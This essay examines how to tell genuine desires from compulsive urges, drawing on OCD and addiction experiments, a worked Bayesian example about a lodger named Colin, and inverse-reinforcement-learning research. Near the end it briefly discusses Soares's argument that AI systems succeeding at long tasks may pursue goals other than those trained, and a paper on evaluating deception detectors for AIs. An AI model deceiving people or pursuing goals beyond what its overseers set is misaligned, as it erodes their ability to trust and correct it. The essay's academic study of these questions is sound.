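Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves obsessions, which are unwanted thoughts that keep returning, and compulsions, which are acts such as washing or checking that a person feels driven to repeat. Many people with the disorder know that their compulsions make little sense. According to *Obsessive‐compulsive disorder*, someone may know that washing her hands again is pointless and still keep washing them until they bleed. This has led several psychologists to suggest that compulsions are habits.

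Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning*, tested 21 patients and 30 healthy people. The participants learned by trial and error which responses to pictures earned points. When some outcomes stopped earning points, the patients were worse at holding back the responses that led to them. But the patients had also learned less about which response led to which outcome. They might have kept responding because they didn't know which responses led to the outcomes that had lost their value.

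In a later experiment, reported in *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues (2014) trained patients with the disorder and healthy people to avoid shocks. After three trials with each warning signal, both groups were equally good at stopping when a shock was no longer possible. After another thirty, the patients made more unnecessary responses than the healthy participants. Ignorance doesn't explain this difference, because the patients understood the task equally well and gave similar ratings of how likely a shock was. They also showed no greater physical arousal. People who kept responding reported an urge to do so.

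A different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, the researchers kept the reward the same but made it depend less on the response. The 27 patients then responded more than the 27 healthy people, even though the patients correctly reported that their responses now made less difference. Their behavior was much like Radio Man's would be if he kept pressing a switch he knew was broken.

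Gillan and Robbins take the theory further by suggesting that a compulsion may cause an obsession, though people usually assume the reverse. A woman who finds herself driven to wash, for example, may conclude that she must be afraid of contamination. They compare this with a well-known experiment in which people did a very boring task. Those who then told newcomers that it was interesting later rated it more favourably, apparently to bring their opinion into line with what they had said.

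Gillan and Robbins also have some direct evidence. When they asked the patients in the shock experiment why they had kept responding to the disconnected side, many mentioned habit, but some said they thought they could still get a shock, even though they had rated one as very unlikely moments earlier. Gillan and Robbins think such a belief could survive because a person who always responds never finds out that no shock would have followed anyway. This evidence is suggestive but exploratory, and we may not learn much about a fear of germs that has lasted twenty years from an explanation someone makes up for a pedal press.

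The experiments also can't show whether the patients have unusually strong habits or unusually weak control over ordinary ones, because, as de Wit and colleagues point out, the devaluation test gives the same result in both cases. Some evidence favours weak control. In another study that Gillan and Robbins describe, people chose between two wheels that showed different numbers of points and the chances of winning them. Nothing was repeated, so no habit could build up, but the patients still made less use of a comparison that healthy people use to avoid later regret. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports a brain-scanning version of the shock experiment with 37 patients and 33 healthy people. According to de Wit and colleagues, the patients' persistence was associated with excessive activity in the caudate, a region that helps to control goal-directed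 action, but not with any difference in the putamen, which is more closely linked to habits.

A 2026 review, *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, treats the two explanations as complementary, because weak goal-directed control would leave a person more dependent on habits. But weak control can't be enough to produce a compulsion. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* notes that patients' relatives may share the tendency without having any symptoms.

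### Safety and relief

The older view is that compulsions have a purpose. A person may wash for safety, to avoid catching a disease, or for relief from the distress that the thought of germs causes. The habit theory rejects both explanations. *A trans-diagnostic perspective on obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes the theory as suggesting that compulsions "are not a search for safety", and that the compulsive urge causes the feeling that things are "not just right" rather than resulting from it.

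Gillan and Robbins object that the older view can't explain patients' insight. A man may know that flicking a light switch won't prevent a traffic accident, yet feel compelled to flick it. This objection is strong if his goal is to prevent the accident, but much weaker if his goal is relief, because he may be right that flicking the switch will make him feel better.

Insight doesn't entirely rule out a search for safety either, because a person can think a disaster is very unlikely and still take an easy precaution. The healthy students in de Wit and colleagues' shock experiment weren't completely certain they were safe. On a scale where 100 meant a signal would definitely not lead to a shock, they gave the disconnected side an average of about 85. Pressing a pedal takes almost no effort, so pressing it just in case would not be foolish.

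*Failure Modes of the Will*, an editorial about the brain-scanning experiment, argues that mistaken goals don't easily explain why patients persist, because the patients understood the situation as well as healthy people did. But patients could agree with healthy people about how likely a shock is and still mind the risk more. If so, they could be acting to stay safe.

The reported urge makes the shock experiment harder to interpret. After the experimenters disconnected the wires, pressing no longer served to prevent a shock, but it could still relieve an urge to press. A patient who pressed because she expected to feel better afterwards would be acting for a goal, even though the test would classify her response as a habit. Gillan and Robbins think the habit produces the urge. They may be right, but a patient who has the urge still has a reason to want to get rid of it.

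Relief can help explain an act in two ways, however. If washing has calmed a woman in the past, the calm may have strengthened the connection between seeing a dirty handle and going to the tap. She may then wash out of habit, with no thought of how she will feel afterwards. Or she may wash because she expects it to calm her now. Relief explains her washing in both cases, but it is her goal only in the second. Psychologists often say that relief "reinforces" an act, which could mean either.

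Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, studied avoidance and mood in 443 adults online. Participants could prevent a scream or the scrape of metal on slate by pressing a key in time. The experimenters then cut one of the sounds to 15% of its volume and tested whether people still pressed the key when its signal appeared. Those who did tended to report more anxiety and depression. They also tended to report a stronger urge to respond, though this correlation was modest (0.28). Anxiety and depression statistically accounted for the link between persistent avoidance and the severity of people's drinking, binge eating, gambling, binge-watching and obsessive-compulsive symptoms.

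Sallie and colleagues propose that habitual avoidance makes people feel worse, which in turn sustains compulsive behaviour. Their findings fit that idea, but the study didn't follow people over time, so we can't tell which came first. It is also doubtful that everyone who persisted did so out of habit, because someone who is already anxious may think it worth pressing a key to avoid even a quiet scream.

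Addiction researchers have the same dispute. The psychologist Lee Hogarth argues that addictive drug use is mostly goal-directed. On his view, people take drugs for the effects they expect, and low mood makes them value those effects more. He adds that most human studies have not found drug users to be especially prone to habits. He suspects that in the exceptions, participants weren't fully engaged with the task and so never learned which response led to which outcome. The same problem makes the 2011 experiment on OCD hard to interpret.

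Hogarth's view fits people who take heroin when they are sad, and Leah, who changed suppliers and moved her dental appointment. It fits less well with the rats that worked for alcohol they had learned to associate with nausea, although their task required far less thought than finding a dealer does. Incentive salience can make a drug attractive to someone who expects neither pleasure nor relief from it, so it is hard to say whether acting on that attraction is pursuing a goal. It is also unclear whether Omar was pursuing one. He may have expected heroin to make a lonely afternoon bearable, or the sight of it alone may have prompted him.

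### Ten washes

Grace washes her hands ten times whenever she has touched a door handle. *Obsessive‐compulsive disorder* classes washing once after using the toilet as goal-directed and washing ten times as an automatic response. But the number of washes doesn't determine whether the washing is goal-directed. If Grace mistakenly believes that nine washes leave some germs behind, her tenth is as goal-directed as anyone else's first. She also has to keep count, which is hard without paying attention.

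She might be washing in order to have clean hands, to complete the ritual or to end the urge, or she might have no further goal. These possibilities predict different behaviour if we change one thing at a time:

| What Grace is after | What we change | What we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean hands | A test she trusts shows that her hands are already clean | She doesn't wash |
| Completing the ritual | The phone rings after the sixth wash, when she is sure her hands are clean | She goes back to finish, or starts again from one |
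| Ending the urge | While she has the urge, she can end it just as quickly without washing | She leaves the tap alone |
| Nothing beyond the act | Any of these | She washes when she sees the tap, whatever she has learned |

Grace might in turn want clean hands in order to avoid illness. To check, we could convince her that the dirt on the door handle is harmless. If she still washes, but would not have washed after the trusted test, she wants to be clean whether or not dirt is dangerous.

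The ritual is a harder case because a person may want to complete it for the sake of something else. Grace might go back to the tap after the phone call because she believes that an unfinished ritual will bring bad luck, or because she can't bear the feeling of leaving it unfinished. To find out whether completion matters to her in itself, we would have to remove both the belief and the feeling. Perhaps few people would still care about completion without them. If Grace would, she is rather like Martin, who wanted radios on and could see nothing good in having them on.

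To test whether Grace washes for relief, we need to offer her another way to end the urge while she still has it, and let her choose. Suppose we offer a pill that she believes works as quickly as washing, and she has no other objection to it. If relief is all she wants, she should take the pill. If she goes to the tap, either something else matters to her or she is acting out of habit. Giving her a pill that prevents the urge wouldn't settle the question, because she would stop washing even if the urge had been making her wash without her aiming at relief.

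We could also take away the relief and leave the urge in place. Suppose Grace has taken a medicine and knows that, for the next hour, it will stop washing from calming her. If she wants only relief, she now has no reason to wash. If she still washes as readily as before, relief may have helped create the habit, but it isn't her goal now.

A common treatment for OCD, exposure with response prevention, does something a little like this. Patients face whatever triggers their compulsion and refrain from carrying it out. Grace would touch the handle and not wash. If she finds that the urge eventually passes on its own, washing should seem less necessary to end it. But she would also learn that nothing terrible happens when she doesn't wash, and the association between touching the handle and washing might weaken through disuse. So if the treatment works, we can't tell from that which explanation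 was right.

*Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* describes a version of this treatment in rats. The rats learned to avoid a shock when they heard a tone, and practised for either 8 or 20 days. The experimenters then played the tone without the shock while preventing the rats from making the avoidance response. When the rats could make the response again, 37% of those with 8 days of practice persisted in it, compared with 75% of those with 20. Longer treatment removed the difference. The rats with more practice also showed more anxiety and were slower to learn that the tone was now harmless, so they may still have been trying to stay safe, rather than acting from a habit that had grown stronger with repetition.

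Grace may not have the same aim from one wash to the next. She might begin because she is worried about germs. After the third wash, she might feel sure that her hands are clean but continue because stopping feels unbearable, then do the last two while thinking about dinner. She guides her hands the whole time, turning the water down if it is too hot and picking up the soap if she drops it.

### Tics

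Tics are sudden, repeated movements or sounds, such as blinking, jerking a shoulder or clearing the throat. Many people with tics feel a growing tension beforehand that eases afterward, and they can often hold the tic back for a time. A tic has no outcome comparable to the clean hands that compulsive hand-washing can aim at, so if it has a goal, the goal is presumably either to make a particular movement or sound or to end the tension.

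Some tics may have no goal. If Sam's shoulder jerks before he notices anything, and he can't correct the movement halfway, it is something that happens to him. The mechanism that controls his muscles may produce the same jerk every time, but on Frankfurt's view Sam isn't guiding it. At other times he may feel the tension, hold the jerk back until a meeting ends, and then let it happen in the corridor. This suggests that he expects something from the movement, though choosing when to release it isn't the same as guiding it.

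We could test whether he wants relief by giving him another way to get it. Suppose he finds that pressing his elbow against his side ends the tension just as well, and he starts doing that instead. Then he probably wasn't attached to jerking his shoulder. If the tension ends but he still feels he has to jerk his shoulder in exactly the right way, either the movement itself matters to him or he has a second urge that pressing his elbow doesn't relieve.

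Gillan and Robbins suggest that the urge before a tic may be a product of habit. They quote George Eliot's *Silas Marner* on repeating some trivial movement "until the repetition has bred a want". If they are right, Sam's shoulder may have begun to jerk for no purpose, and the tension may have come later. But once he feels the tension, he can try to get rid of it, and he can even plan to, for example by practising with his elbow on Wednesday because he has a job interview on Friday. He would then pass the planning test for a desire to be free of the tension, although he has never made a plan so that he could jerk his shoulder.

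## Inferring goals from behaviour

We usually have to infer other people's goals from their behaviour. Sam can feel the tension before his shoulder jerks, but a stranger sitting opposite him on a train sees only the jerk. People act repeatedly on both strong desires and urges, so an observer notices repetition first, but it is nearly useless for telling the two apart.

### Ten radios and a packet of batteries

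Nadia's lodger, Colin, turns on every silent radio he passes. She thinks he either wants radios to be on or has a mere urge to turn them on. He also straightens her pictures whenever he sees a crooked one, so she initially thinks an urge is four times as likely as a desire, which makes the odds on a desire 1 to 4. Whenever she sees something new, she multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of what she saw if Colin has a desire, divided by its probability if he has a mere urge. The numbers are invented.

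In his first week, Colin turns on ten radios. Suppose that under either explanation he had a 95% chance of turning on each one. The probability of ten in a row is then about 0.6 under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. They would not change if he turned on another hundred radios.

Nadia can be fairly sure from the repetition that Colin has some stable disposition to turn radios on. If he had done so only when he was in the mood, say half the time, the chance of ten in a row would have been about one in a thousand. But both of her explanations imply a stable disposition, so the repetition doesn't help her choose between them.

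Then Colin gets notice of a power cut and buys batteries for the kitchen radio two days before it. Nadia puts the probability of this at 0.3 if he has a desire, since people often forget or don't bother, and at 0.01 if he has a mere urge. Two weeks later, he asks her to take the radios out of the rooms he uses. She thinks this would be unusual for someone who wants radios on (0.02) but less so for someone who is tired of reaching for them (0.2).

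| What Colin does | Probability if he has a desire | Probability if he has a mere urge | Odds on a desire afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on ten radios | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 to 4 |
| Buys batteries in advance | 0.3 | 0.01 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Asks Nadia to remove the radios | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.75 to 1 |

The probability of a desire rises from 20% to 88%, then falls to 43%. One trip to the shop changes Nadia's estimate more than any number of switches. If Colin had not bought batteries, she would have learned much less, because the ratio would have been 0.7 to 0.99 and the odds would have fallen only to about 1 to 5.7.

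The answer depends heavily on the small probabilities. If a man with a mere urge had a 0.05 chance of buying the batteries, perhaps to be helpful, the purchase would have raised the odds only to 1.5 to 1. The figure of 0.02 is also doubtful, because people often disown desires they have. If Nadia thought that a man who wanted radios on had a 0.1 chance of asking her to remove them, his request would have lowered the odds only from 7.5 to 3.75.

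She also has to work out each probability given what she has already seen. For the request, she should ask how likely someone who had just bought batteries would be to make it. If Colin had moved a phone call so that he could go to the shop for the batteries, she shouldn't count the moved call and the purchase as two independent pieces of evidence.

### When both explanations are true

Odds of 0.75 to 1 suggest that Nadia is close to undecided, but she has left out the possibility that Colin has both a desire and a separate urge. He may like to hear voices in the kitchen and also find himself reaching for radios in the hall and bathroom that he would rather leave alone.

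She could also allow for Colin having both the desire and the urge, and give this the same starting weight as a desire alone. The weights are then 1 for a desire alone, 4 for an urge alone and 1 for both. If Colin has both, he is as likely to buy batteries as anyone with the desire (0.3), and she might put the chance of his asking her to remove the radios at 0.1. Multiplying each weight by the two probabilities for that case gives 0.006 for a desire alone, 0.008 for an urge alone and 0.03 for both, so the probability that he has both is now about 68%.

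The first two figures are still in the ratio of 0.75 to 1, so her original calculation was correct. It was misleading because she treated evidence for an urge as evidence against a desire. Someone could easily make the same mistake about an addict who saves up for a drug one week and throws it away the next.

### Working backwards from choices

Researchers in psychology and AI have written programs that make comparisons like Nadia's among many possible motives. Psychologists often call the method *inverse planning*, and a closely related method in AI is *inverse reinforcement learning*. An ordinary planning program works out what to do to reach a given goal, while an inverse one starts with what someone did and looks for goals that would have made it sensible.

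This requires an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that a person chooses an action with a probability proportional to *e*^(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility and α measures how reliably the person picks the best option. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this assumption in its model. If one of two cafés is worth one unit more to her than the other, she chooses it 50% of the time when α is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The program calculates how probable her actual choices would be under each possible set of utilities, then updates its probabilities as Nadia did.

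According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), researchers often prefer inferring people's goals to copying what they do, partly because a goal can carry over to new environments. If we know that Ruth wants to hear voices, we can guess what she will pack for the cottage, which we couldn't do from a list of the switches she has pressed.

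The assumption of rough rationality is also the main weakness of this approach. Given Colin's first ten radios, such a program would infer that he values having radios on, because that would make his behaviour rational. It couldn't infer that he has a mere urge, because it only compares different goals. It could attribute the behaviour to random error, but ten random errors in a row would be unusual.

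Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program might predict her smoking accurately and still be wrong about what she values. They wanted a program that could recognise systematic mistakes like hers.

### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Their model allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. In their simplest version, a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. So $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, and a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

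Alice and Beth both discount like this. From where they start, both would rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which runs past the doughnut shop, and stops there for a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call her *naive*, because she didn't foresee that she would want the doughnut more when she was close to it. Beth is *sophisticated*. She knows she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

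The model of Evans and colleagues accounts for utilities, beliefs, discounting and random error together. In one example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting implies that she prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was an error. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. That is only slightly better than even, but a simple count of her meals would favour doughnuts.

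To test whether people reason this way, they showed 120 people the two routes, after earlier episodes suggesting that the walker preferred the café. People gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice had given in to temptation and Beth had avoided it. Without those episodes, Beth's detour is more ambiguous, because she might, for example, have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

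This improves on treating every lapse as noise, but it isn't quite a model of urges. In it, Alice values doughnuts and gives in because she discounts later rewards too steeply. She would have taken the same route if the sight of the shop had merely set off an urge. We could test the two explanations by hiding the shop behind a hoarding. If Alice knows the shop is there and discounts too steeply, she should still go in, because the doughnut is as near as before. If seeing the shop caused her to go in, she should now walk on to the café.

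### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a program could infer both a person's goals and her irrationality from her behaviour, without such assumptions about how people go wrong. In their model, a *reward function*, R, measures how good each action is in each situation. A *planner*, p, which includes all the person's biases and limitations, turns R into a *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer has to infer both p and R from π.

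They make the task as easy as they can by supposing that the observer already knows the whole policy. Yet *any* reward function still fits it, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy regardless. At least four kinds of pair would account for everything Radio Man does:

1. He has the goal of getting radios on and pursues it fairly competently.
2. He has no goal at all, and his planner gives the same responses whatever he might have wanted.
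3. His only goal in each situation is to do exactly what he does, and he always does what is best by that standard.
4. He wants radios to be *off*, and his planner systematically works against what he wants.

A mere urge resembles the second pair, since it is a fixed response with no goal behind it. The fourth pair seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't eliminate it. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the first pair into the fourth only requires reversing the reward function and the planner, which adds very little to the program's length.

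The second and third pairs do even better, because they are among the simplest pairs that fit the policy. Anyone who knows a planner and a reward function can calculate the policy from them, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The second and third pairs consist of little more than the policy and a short instruction.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a pair we would find reasonable is probably more complicated, because it has to record how biased the person is and where. For instance, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language that gave any favoured pair a very short name.

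They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Nadia used several such assumptions. She based her figures of 0.3 and 0.01 on ideas about what desires and urges lead people to do, which she couldn't have got just by watching Colin.

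A sceptic could still say that buying batteries was one more fixed response, set off by the notice about the power cut, and could say the same about everything Ruth did in the week of her power cut. But if Colin's "fixed responses" would lead him to prepare for power cuts, pack radios and rearrange his plans whenever he learned that this would keep radios on, the planning test would still count his state as a desire.

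This doesn't fully remove the problem, because which goal a plan serves depends on what the planner believes. Colin might think that new batteries make radios quieter, and buy them because he hates the noise. Nadia ignores this possibility because she assumes, surely correctly, that adults know what batteries do.

### Later attempts

Both papers are now fairly old. Armstrong and Mindermann already mention a promising attempt to learn the planner as well, by starting with a roughly rational one and adjusting it to fit someone with systematic biases. Later work on the problem includes *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) and *Human irrationality* (2021).

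*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on the movements of simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian has preferences among six kinds of destination, with four places of each kind, and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. From a pedestrian's past walks and the start of the current one, the network estimates these preferences and beliefs and predicts where he is going. If he used to visit a place often but hasn't lately, this suggests he thinks it has closed.

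The network estimates a pedestrian's desires and beliefs separately, so the researchers can alter one and see how the predictions change. When they replaced his estimated preferences with a preference for another kind of activity, the predicted destinations shifted to places suited to that activity. When they marked a place as closed in his estimated beliefs, the network generally predicted that he was less likely to go there, though the effect was complicated.

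Doering and colleagues accept that any finite record of behaviour still fits many combinations of mental states. They trained the network using the simulated pedestrians' actual desires and beliefs, and they assume that a pedestrian takes a nearly shortest path to his goal. Their method could help Nadia estimate *which* goal Colin has, but she couldn't use it to discover that he has none, because every pedestrian in the simulation has one.

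### Goals in artificial systems

Researchers can examine an artificial system's internals as well as its behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither approach gives an objective measure of whether a system has a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard start with a behavioural measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, which counts a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming it pursues that goal as effectively as possible. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores highly, unlike one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard then remove the cheese. Wandering is now as good a way to get cheese as any other, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. The same happens if we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows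 the mouse whichever way it turns. Colin's first ten radios posed a somewhat similar problem, because every explanation Nadia considered led to the same behaviour.

Their more general objection is that we can always describe a goal more finely. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, cheese now or cheese later, or just an end to its hunger. This is true, but we can still test some of these descriptions. To find out whether the mouse would go for cheese that it can eat only tomorrow, we can offer it some. We can't test every description, but we seldom need to.

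Looking inside systems is also difficult because two systems may pursue the same goal by completely different mechanisms, so what a researcher learns from one may not apply to another. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. This is a useful warning, but the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, which is a goal only in a minimal sense. The experiment doesn't show that larger systems hold no detectable traces of their goals. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may still be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear.

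Other philosophers are more willing to say that some artificial systems have desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss *language agents*, which combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose designers gave one agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and included their suggestions in its plans.

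Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent meets Stalnaker's definition of desire, since it is disposed to do what would bring about a successful party if its beliefs were true. It also counts as having desires under *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Its many separate conversations would be hard to explain without the goal of a party. A thermometer doesn't qualify, because treating it as a simple physical device explains its behaviour at least as well. However, the agent may have no desires if desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure.

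The party is better evidence than Stalnaker's definition for telling desires from compulsive urges. It involved making a round of visits on one day for the sake of something on another, which Radio Man never did. Stalnaker's definition arguably covers Radio Man too, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that such theories allow even quite simple learning programs to have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also discuss coding agents, which break a task into parts, write programs, test them and try again when a plan fails. They think this behaviour is naturally described in terms of desires and intentions, but list several reasons for doubt. The user sets the goal, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. The system's dispositions may be a patchwork of its training and instructions, and a small change in wording may produce very different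 behaviour.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Where a goal came from doesn't seem to matter much, since Ruth might have learned to like voices in the house from her mother. The lack of memory matters more to the planning test, because nobody can keep a plan for next month without some record of it. But the Smallville agents carry memories from one day to the next, so this obstacle can in principle be overcome.

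Goldstein and Levinstein take instability most seriously. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own desires, or that the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. They leave the question open. An experimenter could make some progress by changing the wording of a request while keeping the task the same, then changing what would accomplish the task while keeping the wording the same. If the agent does what accomplishes the task in both cases, we have some reason to attribute a goal to it.

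Nate Soares, a researcher on risks from AI, argues that a system that succeeds at a long real-world task must keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way, because surprises keep arising and nobody can write out a complete plan in advance. He says this is wanting, in the sense that matters for predicting behaviour, so we should expect systems that succeed at long tasks to show more of it. He doesn't claim that they will want what people trained them to pursue.

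One reply is that a system may just be good at answering questions of the form "what should I do to get X?" Someone who keeps asking it such questions and carrying out the answers may achieve X. But the system would have been just as helpful with Y, so it is odd to say that it wants X. Defenders of the link can answer that the system and whatever keeps asking the questions together pursue X. Critics say that a user can still replace that goal by asking for something else, whereas arguments about dangerous AI usually concern goals that people can't easily replace.

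Another reply is that a chess program may plan many moves ahead and answer everything its opponent does, but do nothing to save the game if someone tips over the board. So success at planning in one area doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue the goal more widely. Soares is more convincing about tasks in an unpredictable world, where something has to keep steering towards the target. But even then the target may not last beyond the task, just as Radio Man steers towards a working radio only until he leaves the room.

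### The observations that help most

An observer learns most from behaviour that is likely if a person has a desire but unlikely if they have only an urge.

One sign of a goal is finding new means when the usual ones fail. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that the door opens when it whines. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it probably has only a learned response.

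Finding new means is better evidence of a goal than of a desire, since Radio Man, who has a compulsive urge, also looks for the plug. It is more informative if it involves a delay. Suppose the kitchen radio's cable breaks on Monday, and the only shop that sells replacements is closed until Thursday. If Colin goes there on Thursday without having seen the radio that day, his motive has lasted without the sight of the radio to prompt it.

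Actions also tell us more if they serve two aims at once. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that combining goals isn't the same as combining the behaviour each would produce. They imagine a rat that could take one path to a large cheese and a small blue one, or another path to the large cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averaged the two paths, it would walk between the small cheeses and miss both. If it had the combined goal, it would visit each in turn. Similarly, if Colin has an urge to turn on the radio and is afraid of waking Nadia's baby, he may reach for the switch and pull his hand back. But if he wants to hear voices and wants the baby to sleep, he is likely to think of headphones.

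**Advance preparation** is stronger evidence, especially if it happens when there is no cue and the person gets nothing else out of it. We still need to check its purpose, because Colin might have bought the batteries for his torch and put them in the radio only because they were there. One useful check is whether the preparation changes when the person or animal learns it is no longer needed. If the electricity company cancels the power cut and Colin returns the unopened packet, he probably bought it for that Thursday. An animal that picks up a tool because the tool itself has become attractive should keep picking it up, at least for a while, after learning that there will be nothing to use it on.

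People also sometimes protect a goal against their own later lapses. Beth's detour makes little sense if she only wants a doughnut, so it is evidence that she wants to eat at the café, though it also suggests that something draws her to doughnuts. Colin might know that he is usually too tired after work to charge his portable radio, and ask Nadia to remind him. A mere urge to charge it would give him no reason to arrange a reminder, because an urge does nothing until its cue appears. We have to look at which motive a precaution serves, as with Omar, who gave his brother his bank card. We learn less when someone takes no precautions, because she may just be naive about herself, as Alice was.

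Finally, we can see how the behaviour **transfers to new settings**. A desire should carry over to new things that serve the same outcome, while an urge should carry over to new things that resemble the old cue. Suppose Colin moves into a flat where the radio is a plain box that turns on when someone speaks to it, and the oven has a dial just like the one on Nadia's old kitchen radio. If he wants to hear voices, he will soon talk to the box, and he will use the oven only to cook. If he has only an urge, he may ignore the box for weeks and keep finding that he has turned on the oven.
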